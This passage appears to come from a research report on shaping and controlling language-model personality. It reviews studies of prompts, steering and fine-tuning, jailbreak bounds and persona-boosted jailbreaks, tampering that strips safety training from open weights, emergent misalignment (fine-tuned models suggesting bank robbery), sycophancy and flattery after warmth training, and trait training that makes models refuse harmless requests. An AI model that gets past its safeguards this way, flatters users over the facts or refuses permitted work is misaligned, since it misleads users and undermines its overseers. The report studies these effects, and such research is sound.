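| Pretrained, prefix of 8 heads and 4 tails | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

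A prefix needs equal numbers of heads and tails to start at 0.50. Among such balanced prefixes, the empty one comes closest to the figure after one head and HHTT comes closest to the figure after ten, so no balanced prefix fits both. An unbalanced prefix can nearly match both figures, but it favours heads from the start and is badly wrong after a tail.

The target requires a belief with two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8. The pretrained predictor starts with a flat belief, and any prefix turns it into a single peak that narrows as the prefix gets longer. But if pretraining had included only coins with chances of 1/3 and 2/3, a balanced prefix would produce two equal peaks.

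The second problem arises with a device that strictly alternates heads and tails. The formula keeps predicting about 0.5 however long the prefix HTHTHT… becomes, because it counts heads and tails but ignores their order. Predicting the alternation would require a different formula, and no sequence given to the predictor can change the formula it uses.

### Soft prompts and weight tuning

Genewein and colleagues tested the theory on two small neural networks, a transformer and an older design called an LSTM. They pretrained both on flips of random coins and then adapted them in several ways. A hard prompt consists of real tokens, here heads and tails. A soft prompt replaces the tokens with vectors of arbitrary numbers, which gradient descent adjusts. A soft prompt leaves the weights unchanged but requires access to the model's internals, so a customer with only text access can't use one.

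For a single coin with a 0.2 chance of heads, a soft prompt of six vectors made both networks' predictions optimal. An exhaustive search found no hard prompt of six flips that did the same. Six flips are too little evidence to determine the coin's bias, but a soft prompt of the same length can put the network into an internal state that no sequence of six flips would produce.

On the mix of two coins, soft prompts improved the predictions but did not make them optimal, even with 25 vectors. Tuning all the weights made them optimal, as did LoRA on the transformer. This is the clearest experimental case of a weight change producing behaviour that prompts did not. Tuning also changes the network's predictions for its original task, so the developer needs a copy of the old weights to preserve them.

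Surprisingly, a soft prompt brought an untrained transformer close to the optimum on the same mix, though the transformer's predictions quickly got worse on sequences longer than the 50 flips used for tuning. The Bayesian theory doesn't fully cover soft prompts, because no source in pretraining could have produced them. Genewein and colleagues consider the limits of soft prompts unclear.

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) show in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* that what prompts can achieve depends on the model. They constructed a transformer that, with the right soft prompt, can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions as closely as desired. They also proved that for a given single-layer transformer, there are simple datasets that no soft prompt of any length can make it memorise. Hard prompts fail on these datasets too, because every hard prompt is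 equivalent to some soft one.

### What no text can do

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts made only of real tokens. It defines a task as a finite list of questions with required answers, and puts the same prompt before every question. The prompt succeeds if the average loss on the answers is below a chosen level. Its length may grow no faster than a fixed power of the longest answer's length.

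For certain sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can be prompted to give every possible set of answers at the required loss. The proof constructs two questions whose outputs become more alike as the prompt gets longer, so the prompt cannot produce very different answers to them. This result depends on answers having no length limit. Yu and colleagues show that if answers have a maximum length, a transformer designed around the questions can be prompted to give any set of answers.

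A prompt much shorter than the answer has too little influence on it, because it barely changes the average loss per token. There are also too few short prompts to produce every long answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁵⁰ prompts of 50 tokens but 10¹⁰⁰⁰ answers of 200 tokens. If the model always picks its most likely next token, each prompt leads to one answer, so 50-token prompts can produce almost none of the 200-token answers.

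This limit is less serious for personality because the support company would accept any of a vast number of warm and candid replies, rather than one particular string. The theorem also concerns the prompt's influence on each token given the answer so far. If a prompt makes the opening sentences warm, those sentences can help keep the rest warm after the prompt's own influence has faded.

Yu and colleagues prove that when the prompt is long enough relative to the answer, the model gives nearly the same answer to all questions that have the same length and end with the same token. If N such questions need different answers, the average loss is at least about log N, so the model does no better than guessing among the N answers.

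The attention formula suggests why. Suppose a layer can give one token at most 148 times as much attention as another, which corresponds to a difference of 5 in relevance score. A 20-token question could then receive up to 75 percent of the attention after a 1,000-token prompt, but at most 0.3 percent after a million-token prompt. The theorem doesn't give the length at which this becomes a problem for a particular commercial model. Yu and colleagues show that prompts proportional in length to the answer can avoid both problems, but only for some transformers and tasks.

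Even when a suitable prompt exists, finding it can be hard. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. Software can quickly check a proposed prompt, but there is no known fast method that always determines whether a suitable one exists. Such a method would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a specially built transformer, so it describes the worst case. Prompt optimizers regularly find good prompts for real models, though they can't guarantee that these are the best ones.

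Yu and colleagues also calculate how many examples a company needs before it can trust a prompt's measured success rate. The number grows in proportion to the prompt's length. For a 50-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, their formula requires about 477,000 examples to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that the success rate on new questions is within ten percentage points of the measured rate. It requires so many because the guarantee covers any prompt a search might pick after seeing the examples. A company that fixes its prompt first and then tests it on fresh conversations needs only about 185 for the same precision.

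### Internal states that no text produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the activations that steering does. Prompts can be listed one by one, so they reach only scattered points in the continuous space of activations. Adding a steering vector moves the activation to one of these points with probability zero.

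The test used three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and an algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary until one reproduces a given activation. The algorithm recovered the prompts behind ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. The closest-matching tokens usually spelled out the original question, so the model gave an ordinary, unsteered reply.

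A developer doesn't need an exact match. The theorem applies even to a steering vector too weak to change a single word, so it doesn't show that prompts can't produce steered behaviour. In another of the paper's experiments, putting 32 to 64 examples in the prompt made a model stop refusing requests, as steering had, but moved its activations further from the steered ones.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a search for text that, when added to the end of a prompt, approximates a steering vector's effect. The text reproduced a vector for answering in German almost perfectly, but reproduced a vector for refusal less well. Soft prompts matched the target activations more closely than any real text. A close match did not always produce the behaviour. Only these two behaviours were tested.

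### Which limits matter for personality

A personality is usually more like the single coin than the mix. Minder and colleagues define a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's documents. A model that can infer these predicts the speaker's text better, so pretraining rewards learning many personas. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that post-training then selects and refines one of these personas, the assistant, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, someone who prompts for a warm and candid adviser is asking for something the model can already produce.

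Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how much evidence it takes to switch personas. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers from a persona, such as a narcissistic one, and steered it at the same time. They modelled the log-odds that the next answer would match the persona as

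log-odds = b + am + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the model's initial leaning, m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. Steering acts like a change in the model's prior belief, and each example adds evidence, though less than the one before. If b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, the persona becomes more likely than not after 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces the number of examples to 16.

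The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths not used to fit it. For these yes-or-no answers, a developer with only text access could replace steering with more examples. But Bigelow and colleagues chose personas they expected examples to bring out almost completely, so the result doesn't show that examples can bring out every persona. Such answers are also much easier than writing in character.

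The mixture problem would arise if the company wanted half its conversations to be playful and half formal, each consistent throughout. Even then, a language model has an advantage over the coin predictor, because it was trained on many texts whose opening describes what follows. Genewein and colleagues show that a predictor can be prompted to produce any mix if its pretraining included sources in which the prefix acts as a program for that mix. They call the construction artificial, but a prompt such as "choose one of these two styles at random" works in a similar way. The model might not choose evenly, but the company's software could make the choice itself and send one of two system prompts.

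A genuinely new personality is harder to identify, since nobody has a full list of the characters in a large model's pretraining data. Training can attach a new meaning to a name. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. Before training, the name alone could not have had that effect, but a prompt asking for German could have. For many apparently new personas, a longer prompt can likewise spell out what training would have stored.

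No system prompt can make a model incapable of a personality, because adding one doesn't change how the model responds to any other prompt. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, try to do this by changing the weights. They call a persona inaccessible if its average expression stays below a small ε for every system prompt that requests it and every relevant question. Their method finds the direction in the activations that separates, for example, sycophantic answers from honest and supportive ones. It then trains the model to give honest and supportive answers even when a prompt asks for sycophancy.

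Across six models and five personas, the method consistently suppressed the unwanted persona while keeping replies coherent, with a moderate loss of general ability. Making particular replies less likely had not been enough to remove a persona. When an existing method did this to an impolite Llama 3.1 8B, the model could reproduce much less of the original rude answers, but its score for forgetting the persona rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100 because it was still rude in other ways. Li and colleagues' definition covers every prompt that requests the persona, but their test used five new instructions and 50 new questions for each one.

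## What does each method guarantee when a user pushes against it?

Maiya and colleagues used eight fixed instructions in their break-character test. A customer who wants the support assistant to stop being candid can try hundreds and keep the one that works, so the company would need a worst-case guarantee.

### A theory of the worst case

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, developed a theory called Behavior Expectation Bounds. It scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on one behaviour, such as politeness, and judges a model by the average score of the sentences it produces. The theory treats the model as a mixture of two components:

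P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

The component P₊ behaves well, while P₋ behaves badly, with an average score of at most some negative number γ. Here α is P₋'s share before any prompt, not the strength of a steering vector.

A prompt changes the shares in the same way that text gives a predictor evidence about its source. After a prompt s, the odds of the bad component are

[α / (1 − α)] × P₋(s) / P₊(s).

Text raises these odds when it is more probable under P₋ than under P₊. The rate depends on how distinguishable the two components are, measured by β (unrelated to the β that sets the KL penalty in training). This β is a lower bound on the KL divergence between their next-sentence distributions, so each sentence drawn from P₋ adds at least β to the log-odds on average.

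Suppose β is 5 and log(1/α) is 18, so the bad component starts with a share of about one in 66 million. Each sentence then multiplies its odds by about 148. Its share reaches about 5 percent after three sentences, 88 percent after four and 99.9 percent after five.

Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences is enough to bring the model's average score below γ + ε. With log(1/α) = 18 and ε = 0.01, that is 4.8 sentences for β = 5 and 1.2 sentences for β = 20.

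Using Llama 2 models and behaviours that included agreeableness, they estimated realistic values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so they used a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, fine-tuned to be disagreeable, as a stand-in. About three sentences of the copy's text in the prompt made the original chat model disagreeable too.

### What each defence adds

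The theory also covers a preset system prompt, best-of-n selection and further training, each of which lengthens the prompt that is sure to succeed. The examples below use the values measured for agreeableness: β = 20, an upper limit β′ = 30 on the same divergence, and σ = 7.1 for how much the evidence varies between sentences. The chance δ that the bound fails is set at 10 percent.

| Defence | Sentences added to the sufficient length | Example |
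|---|---|---|
| System prompt of L sentences | (β′/β)L + (σ/β)√(L/δ) + 1 | 19.5 for a ten-sentence prompt |
| Best-of-n | (log n)/β | 0.17 for n = 32 |
| Training that makes P₋ k times rarer | (log k)/β | 0.35 for k = 1,000 |

The system prompt looks much the strongest, but some user prompt is certain to work at these lengths, and shorter ones may work too. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, a preset prompt delayed the change by only about one sentence. In theory, then, a longer system prompt makes the user's success less certain, but it doesn't guarantee the company that the user will fail.

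The assistant's earlier replies also help. When it refuses a request, the refusal stays in the conversation as evidence for P₊, and the user has to write more to outweigh it. In the theorem for conversations, each sentence the assistant has written adds roughly β′/β sentences to the number the user must write.

Training lowers α but, with finite rewards, never brings it to zero. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training may also make the unwanted component easier to reach. Their estimate of β was five times higher for the chat model than for the pretrained one. If training raised log(1/α) from 9 to 18 and β from 4 to 20, the unwanted component would become about 8,000 times rarer, but a prompt of 1.2 sentences would be enough to reach it, down from 3.7.

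The paper that proves the theorem leaves activation steering out of its analysis and calls it a promising alternative. But adding a constant vector to the activations is the same as changing a bias, so a steered model is another fixed model. If it still contains a distinguishable bad component, the theorem applies to it too.

Exact checks on the output keep their guarantee when a user pushes against them, but filters that have to judge meaning offer no such guarantee. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) found in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that more filtering lowered the rate of harmful replies but never to zero, although they measured harm with a crude keyword test.

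### How realistic the assumptions are

One can write any model as a mixture by sorting its training sources into two groups and adding up each group. The theorem also requires that the two components stay distinguishable however long the prompt becomes, and that P₋ keep behaving badly after any text. Few characters are that consistent. For example, a model playing a rude character might still answer a grieving customer kindly.

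Some summaries of the theorem omit these conditions. *Emergence World* (2026), which describes a platform for long-running experiments with AI agents, credits Wolf and colleagues with proving that prompts can elicit any behaviour with positive probability. Positive probability is a weaker condition than the theorem requires, because a language model gives almost every string some positive probability, whether or not the model contains a component that keeps behaving badly.

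The theorem also allows prompts of any length, but this matters little in practice because the estimated prompts are a few sentences long and current models accept much longer ones. A cap on message length would help only if β were small.

The stand-in for P₋ is a weaker point, because a model fine-tuned to be disagreeable may be more extreme than anything inside the original, which would inflate β. Wolf and colleagues reply that the stand-in should resemble the true component if the original was trained on similar data. They also point out that text from the stand-in changed the original model's behaviour at a rate consistent with the theory. This result is good evidence for the mechanism in Llama 2, a 2023 model, but it doesn't establish the numbers for current assistants.

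*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) derives a related limit without assuming a mixture. It proves that no single setting of the weights can exactly meet one requirement on harmful inputs and a different one on harmless inputs. The proof assumes the model is a function so smooth that its values on a small patch of inputs determine its values everywhere. A model that meets the first requirement on such a patch must therefore follow it on harmless inputs too. A model could still come close to meeting both requirements. The proof also needs a continuous patch of inputs, whereas real prompts are separate strings of tokens.

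These results rule out certain proofs of safety, but they don't show how often a real user will succeed. That has to be measured.

### Whose instructions the model follows

Behavior Expectation Bounds treats the system prompt and the user's message as the same kind of evidence. But developers train models to follow the system prompt when the two conflict. This ordering, called the instruction hierarchy, is the main protection for a company that has only text access.

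In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations in scenarios where the system prompt set a rule and the user asked for something that would break it. The models followed the system prompt in 84.6 percent of these conflicts on average, with GPT 5.4 at 98.3 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 at 93.1 percent and Qwen 3 235B at 60.4 percent. Without a conflict, the average success rate was 96.6 percent, so a few of the failures probably had causes other than the user's pressure.

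Models kept to permitted topics and opinions 93.8 percent of the time, but when the rule was to include specified details from a record, they complied only 68.7 percent of the time. The rule about details is the closest to what the support company wants, which is for the assistant to always mention a plan's limits.

The wording of the rule made a large difference. On a set of direct requests, compliance averaged 78.3 percent when the system prompt only stated the rule, and 93.2 percent when it also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. Qwen 3 235B rose from 33.1 to 70.6 percent. A stricter version that also prescribed the exact refusal scored 85.0 percent, but to pass, a reply then had to both follow the rule and use the prescribed refusal.

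Even 93.2 percent is an average over requests built from templates. If failures were independent, a customer with ten attempts would have about a 50 percent chance of getting past such a rule at least once. McCauley and colleagues also tested only single user messages, so their results do not cover a customer who applies pressure over thirty turns.

Smaller open models can favour the user over the system prompt. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined eight models and found that some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and others were unaffected by where an instruction appeared. Llama 3.1 8B, which many experiments on personality control use, usually followed the user. Its activations could be used to predict which instruction it would follow, and steering them along a direction built from several conflicts raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13.2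 to 53.0 percent. White-box access can therefore strengthen a system prompt, but the steered model still disobeyed it almost half the time, and the steering test covered only four conflicts over format, wording and style.

Having a judge model pick the best of several drafts (best-of-n) may not catch the remaining failures. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that judges often preferred replies that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt. On one group of such conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A judge like this would tend to pick the drafts that obeyed the user, so its instructions need to state which rules take priority.

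### How a persona changes resistance

A personality prompt can make a model easier or harder to manipulate. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models ordinary system prompts for each of the Big Five traits. They then ran three existing jailbreak methods, which they had prepared against the models without a persona.

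In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and method, at least one persona made the jailbreak more successful. With one method on Llama 2 7B, the success rate rose from 2 to 58 percent. With another method on Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 54 to as low as 2 percent. Harmful requests without a jailbreak failed under every persona.

No trait was reliably safer. The conscientious persona produced the 56-point rise in Llama 2 7B, but it raised the success rate of one of the other two methods by only 4 points and left the other unchanged. A fall to 2 percent doesn't show that a persona protects the model, because the researchers prepared the jailbreaks without the persona. An attacker who prepared them with it in place might do better. The model developer's published results may not apply to the support company's final system prompt, so the company should repeat its safety tests with that prompt.

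### What the original developer loses by releasing the weights

All of these pressures come from a user who can only write text. Someone running a downloaded copy of the model can also leave out the system prompt, output checks and steering, because these are part of the software around the model. Only what training put into the weights comes with the download, and further training can change that too, as when Sun, Baek and Kim made Llama 3.1 8B disagreeable.

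Safety training is no harder to undo. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened, against nine kinds of change to the weights or activations. For every model, at least one kind of change raised its score for harmful compliance above 0.74 out of 1 while lowering its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth.

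*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenges the view that filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data offers more protection. It reproduced a filtered model's apparent resistance in an unfiltered model by changing only how the weights were parameterised. The resistance therefore seems to depend on how the weights respond to training updates, not on the missing knowledge.

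A developer that publishes weights can therefore make claims about the copy it released, but not about the copies other people run. The support company is in a better position with its downloaded model. As long as it keeps the altered weights and the software around them under its control, its customers still have only text access and its output checks still work.

### How long trained traits last

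Most later training has a purpose other than removing a personality. For example, the company might fine-tune its assistant on new product information and want it to stay warm and candid.

Ordinary task training often leaves traits largely intact. *Objective Matters* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics and tracked its agreement with statements expressing narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. Most changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and training with a KL penalty produced almost no changes.

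Minder and colleagues found that refusals were less durable than values. Further training on 60,000 chemistry-education examples raised the success rate of direct harmful requests from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, whether or not pretraining had included reflections on values. Scores on the constitution and moral dilemmas also fell, but the models trained on reflections from the start of pretraining still scored higher than the others. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training restored the value scores and brought the success rate back to about 2 percent.

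Other ways of disturbing the models showed the same pattern. Changing the marker that opens the assistant's turn broke refusals in every model but barely affected the value scores. Editing the activations to suppress refusals lowered both refusals and value scores, though the models with early reflections still had the best value scores. These models also lost the most resistance to jailbreaks. Replaying old examples protects against accidental damage, but someone who wants to remove a trait would leave them out.

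Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, also found lasting effects from pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, about 1 percent of the training text. After identical post-training, and with a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained with these documents chose the misaligned option in 9 percent of test scenarios, compared with 34 percent for the model trained without them. This was a mild test of durability because the post-training did not reward misaligned behaviour.

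The theory of elasticity predicts that alignment is fragile because pretraining data vastly outnumber alignment data and so pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour (*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, 2026). It also predicts that more deeply aligned models revert faster. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the reversal is incomplete. Its models were trained to write positive film reviews, then trained back until their behaviour matched the starting point. They still gave the original training text a higher probability than a model that had never been trained on it, by up to about 13 percent per token. They also relearned the behaviour faster when their initial training had been longer.

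Unwanted traits also persist through post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* took trait directions from early in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B and found that they still steered the finished assistant. Post-training, mainly the DPO stage, had made the traits less prominent but had not removed the directions, so anyone who can edit the activations can still steer with them.

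Training that rewards the opposite of a trait is a much harder test. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to follow a short constitution. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests written in one format. Halfway through, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers to 60 percent of these requests, compared with 82 percent for the original model after the same reinforcement learning. By the end, the rates were about equal. Continuing to reward the model for following the constitution on other prompts slowed the change but still left the rate at 65 percent.

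In 92 percent of the harmful answers, the models' written reasoning argued that their rules did not apply, compared with 34 percent for the original model, so the models had not simply forgotten the rules. A harmless preference for certain cheeses mostly survived the later training, but a preference for American companies often faded, even when that training did not oppose it. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found character training durable because the later training in those studies did not reward the opposite behaviour. Their own results come from one model and deliberately artificial rewards.

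Some training methods can remove an unwanted habit more durably than others. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to accept a wrong answer when the prompt hinted at it, for example by attributing it to a senior researcher. An assistant that gives in to a confident customer behaves similarly. They then compared ways of removing the habit. Their own method, PEARL, uses reinforcement learning and begins some replies with part of a bad answer, so that the model learns to recover. For the support assistant, such a reply might begin "Great choice!" and earn a reward only if it goes on to say that the plan is too small.

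In GPT-OSS-20B, the habit affected 70.3 percent of the questions the model could otherwise answer correctly. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 5.9 percent and PEARL to 2.0 percent. PEARL also held up best in most tests of further training, including training on the data that had created the habit. But in Qwen3-4B, the effect of supervised fine-tuning lasted longer with a large amount of that data.

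A company may also retrain its assistant on the assistant's own conversations. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) repeated this cycle with seven traits, including sycophancy. Under supervised fine-tuning, traits usually stayed level or faded, though with enough examples one persisted for at least 20 cycles. DPO could strengthen a trait with each cycle when the researchers kept training the same weights and treated the model's recent replies as the preferred ones. This mostly stopped when each cycle started from the original model. If the support company retrains on customers' preferences, it can limit the drift by starting each update from the same saved weights.

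## What else changes when a personality is trained in?

Suppose the support company has trained its model to be warm, and its tests confirm that the replies are warmer. The same weights also produce the model's factual claims, its refusals and its answers to questions the training examples didn't cover, so the training may have changed any of these too.

### Why a change spreads

A training step moves the weights in the direction that makes an example reply A more likely. Call this direction g_A (the gradient of log p(A)) and the step size η. For another reply B, to a different question, the same step changes the log-probability by about

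η × (g_A · g_B).

Suppose a model had only two weights, with g_A = (2, 1) and g_B = (1, 1). A step of 0.1 along g_A would raise log p(B) by 0.3 and make B about 35 percent more likely, although no training example contained B. A reply with the gradient (1, −2) would stay as likely as before.

What a model learned in pretraining largely determines which of its replies change together during later training. In ordinary text, people who give reckless medical advice are often reckless about other things too. A model trained on such advice can therefore reduce its training loss either by learning to be reckless only about medicine or by strengthening a general persona that is reckless about everything.

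### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model.

Researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer to each. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and gave them 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour. All the sets of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and the correct ones did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi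 scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, which sometimes described itself in its reasoning as having a "bad boy persona".

To see what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into simpler components called features, each with a direction that can serve as a steering vector. From 2.1 million features they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Several of the others corresponded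 to sarcasm. The steering results are good evidence that training had strengthened a general persona, because a narrow habit about cars would not respond to a feature associated with morally dubious characters.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers to 17 to 35 percent of test questions, compared with at most 0.4 percent after training on good advice. Steering Gemma 3 27B with one feature raised the rate to 62 percent, higher than any fine-tuning had. Steering misaligned models in the opposite direction lowered the rate to about 1 percent in some of them.

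Vetter and colleagues also collected web pages that strongly activated the harmful features, many of them stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. The form of the examples therefore matters as well as their subject, and companies usually fine-tune on the riskier form, model-written questions and answers.

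### How well corrective training works

Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples of secure code to realign the copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. After this retraining, 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.5 percent after retraining on a similar amount of correct health advice. The copy retrained on health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so correct examples from another field seem to suppress the broader misalignment better than they remove the original tendency to write insecure code.

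Part of such a recovery can come from an irrelevant difference between the datasets. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples were enough to realign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. This result comes from one model, but any company that repairs a model with a small corrective dataset should check that the good and bad examples differ only in the behaviour it wants to change.

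### How far a trait travels

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular relationship between how strongly a model learns a trait in one field and how often it shows the trait in another. They trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe or sycophantic answers and fitted the line

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training field).

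Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. With invented values of a = −0.5 and b = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84 percent of the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs 54 percent of the time. If weaker training reduced the medical rate to 50 percent, the home repair rate would fall to 31 percent.

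Common ways of restraining training moved models along this line without flattening it. Training a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights, or varying weight decay (a penalty on large weights), changed b in Qwen2.5-14B by at most 0.13. These methods reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned. Training only the last three layers did flatten the line for unsafe advice in all ten pairs of fields.

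Sycophancy spread almost one to one whichever layers the researchers trained. If the support company trains its model to agree with customers about plans, the model will probably agree with them about security and refunds as well.

### Warmth and accuracy

All of these experiments trained on bad answers, but a company that wants a warm model would train on good ones. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether this changes only the tone. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on medical questions, trivia, common false beliefs and conspiracy theories.

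| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These are averages over models and tasks. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. A customer who is sure that the Basic plan will cover a team of twelve belongs in the fourth row.

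As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Error rates for these models ranged from 3 points higher than the original to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but length doesn't explain the errors either. The warm and cold examples may still have differed in ways other than warmth.

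Putting the warmth instructions in a system prompt caused a similar but smaller and less consistent loss of accuracy. This fits the side effects of persona prompts described earlier. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), which tested 13 models with 275 personas, also links agreeable persona prompts to sycophancy. Warmth can therefore reduce accuracy even when the weights don't change, though training made the loss worse.

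### Training on difficult customers

In ordinary conversations, people who reply warmly often also agree, so a model that imitates them may learn both habits. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried to separate warmth from agreement. The low-agreeableness persona in the title is the user's. They rewrote the users' messages to be blunt and sceptical, and the assistant's replies to be warm and calm without giving in. The table shows how often four small models complied with 300 harmful requests after each kind of training.

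| Training examples | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 95.7% | 40.3% | 60.7% |
| Original users, warm replies | 51.7% | 56.3% | 49.0% | 36.0% |
| Blunt users, original replies | 18.0% | 22.3% | 35.7% | 32.3% |
| Blunt users, warm and calm replies | 42.3% | 27.7% | 41.3% | 26.7% |

Ordinary warmth training doesn't always weaken refusals: it made two models less safe and two safer. Ibrahim and colleagues also found no general weakening. Training on warm replies to blunt users gave better results than ordinary warmth training on all four models, but only Llama's improvement was statistically significant after the study's correction. SmolLM3 and Qwen still complied slightly more often than before any training. In a second experiment, which used mental-health conversations, the blunt-user method beat ordinary warmth training on both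 safety tests for every model.

The scoring was crude because it counted a reply as safe if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". In one published example, the model responds to a request for torture methods by apologising and saying it isn't sure what the user means. That is safe, but a support assistant that answered awkward questions this way would be useless. Cheung and Yang also didn't test whether their models corrected mistaken users. The support company could still use their idea by including examples in which a customer insists that Basic is enough and the reply stays kind while repeating the five-user limit.

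Training a trait can also improve behavior that the training data doesn't mention. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 66 questionnaire statements about agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability. By default they used undesirable statements such as "I insult people". At each step, software searched for a change to the activations that would make the model agree with the statement, and training then taught the model to disagree despite that change. None of the statements mentioned harmful requests, yet compliance with such requests fell to nearly zero, even under five kinds of jailbreak.

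The model also refused 66 percent of harmless requests that looked harmful, up from 53 percent. It may partly have learned to say no, since every default example ended in "I do not agree with this statement".

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o on Thursday and Friday, April 24 and 25, 2025. The model also endorsed users' doubts and fuelled their anger. By Sunday the company could tell that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

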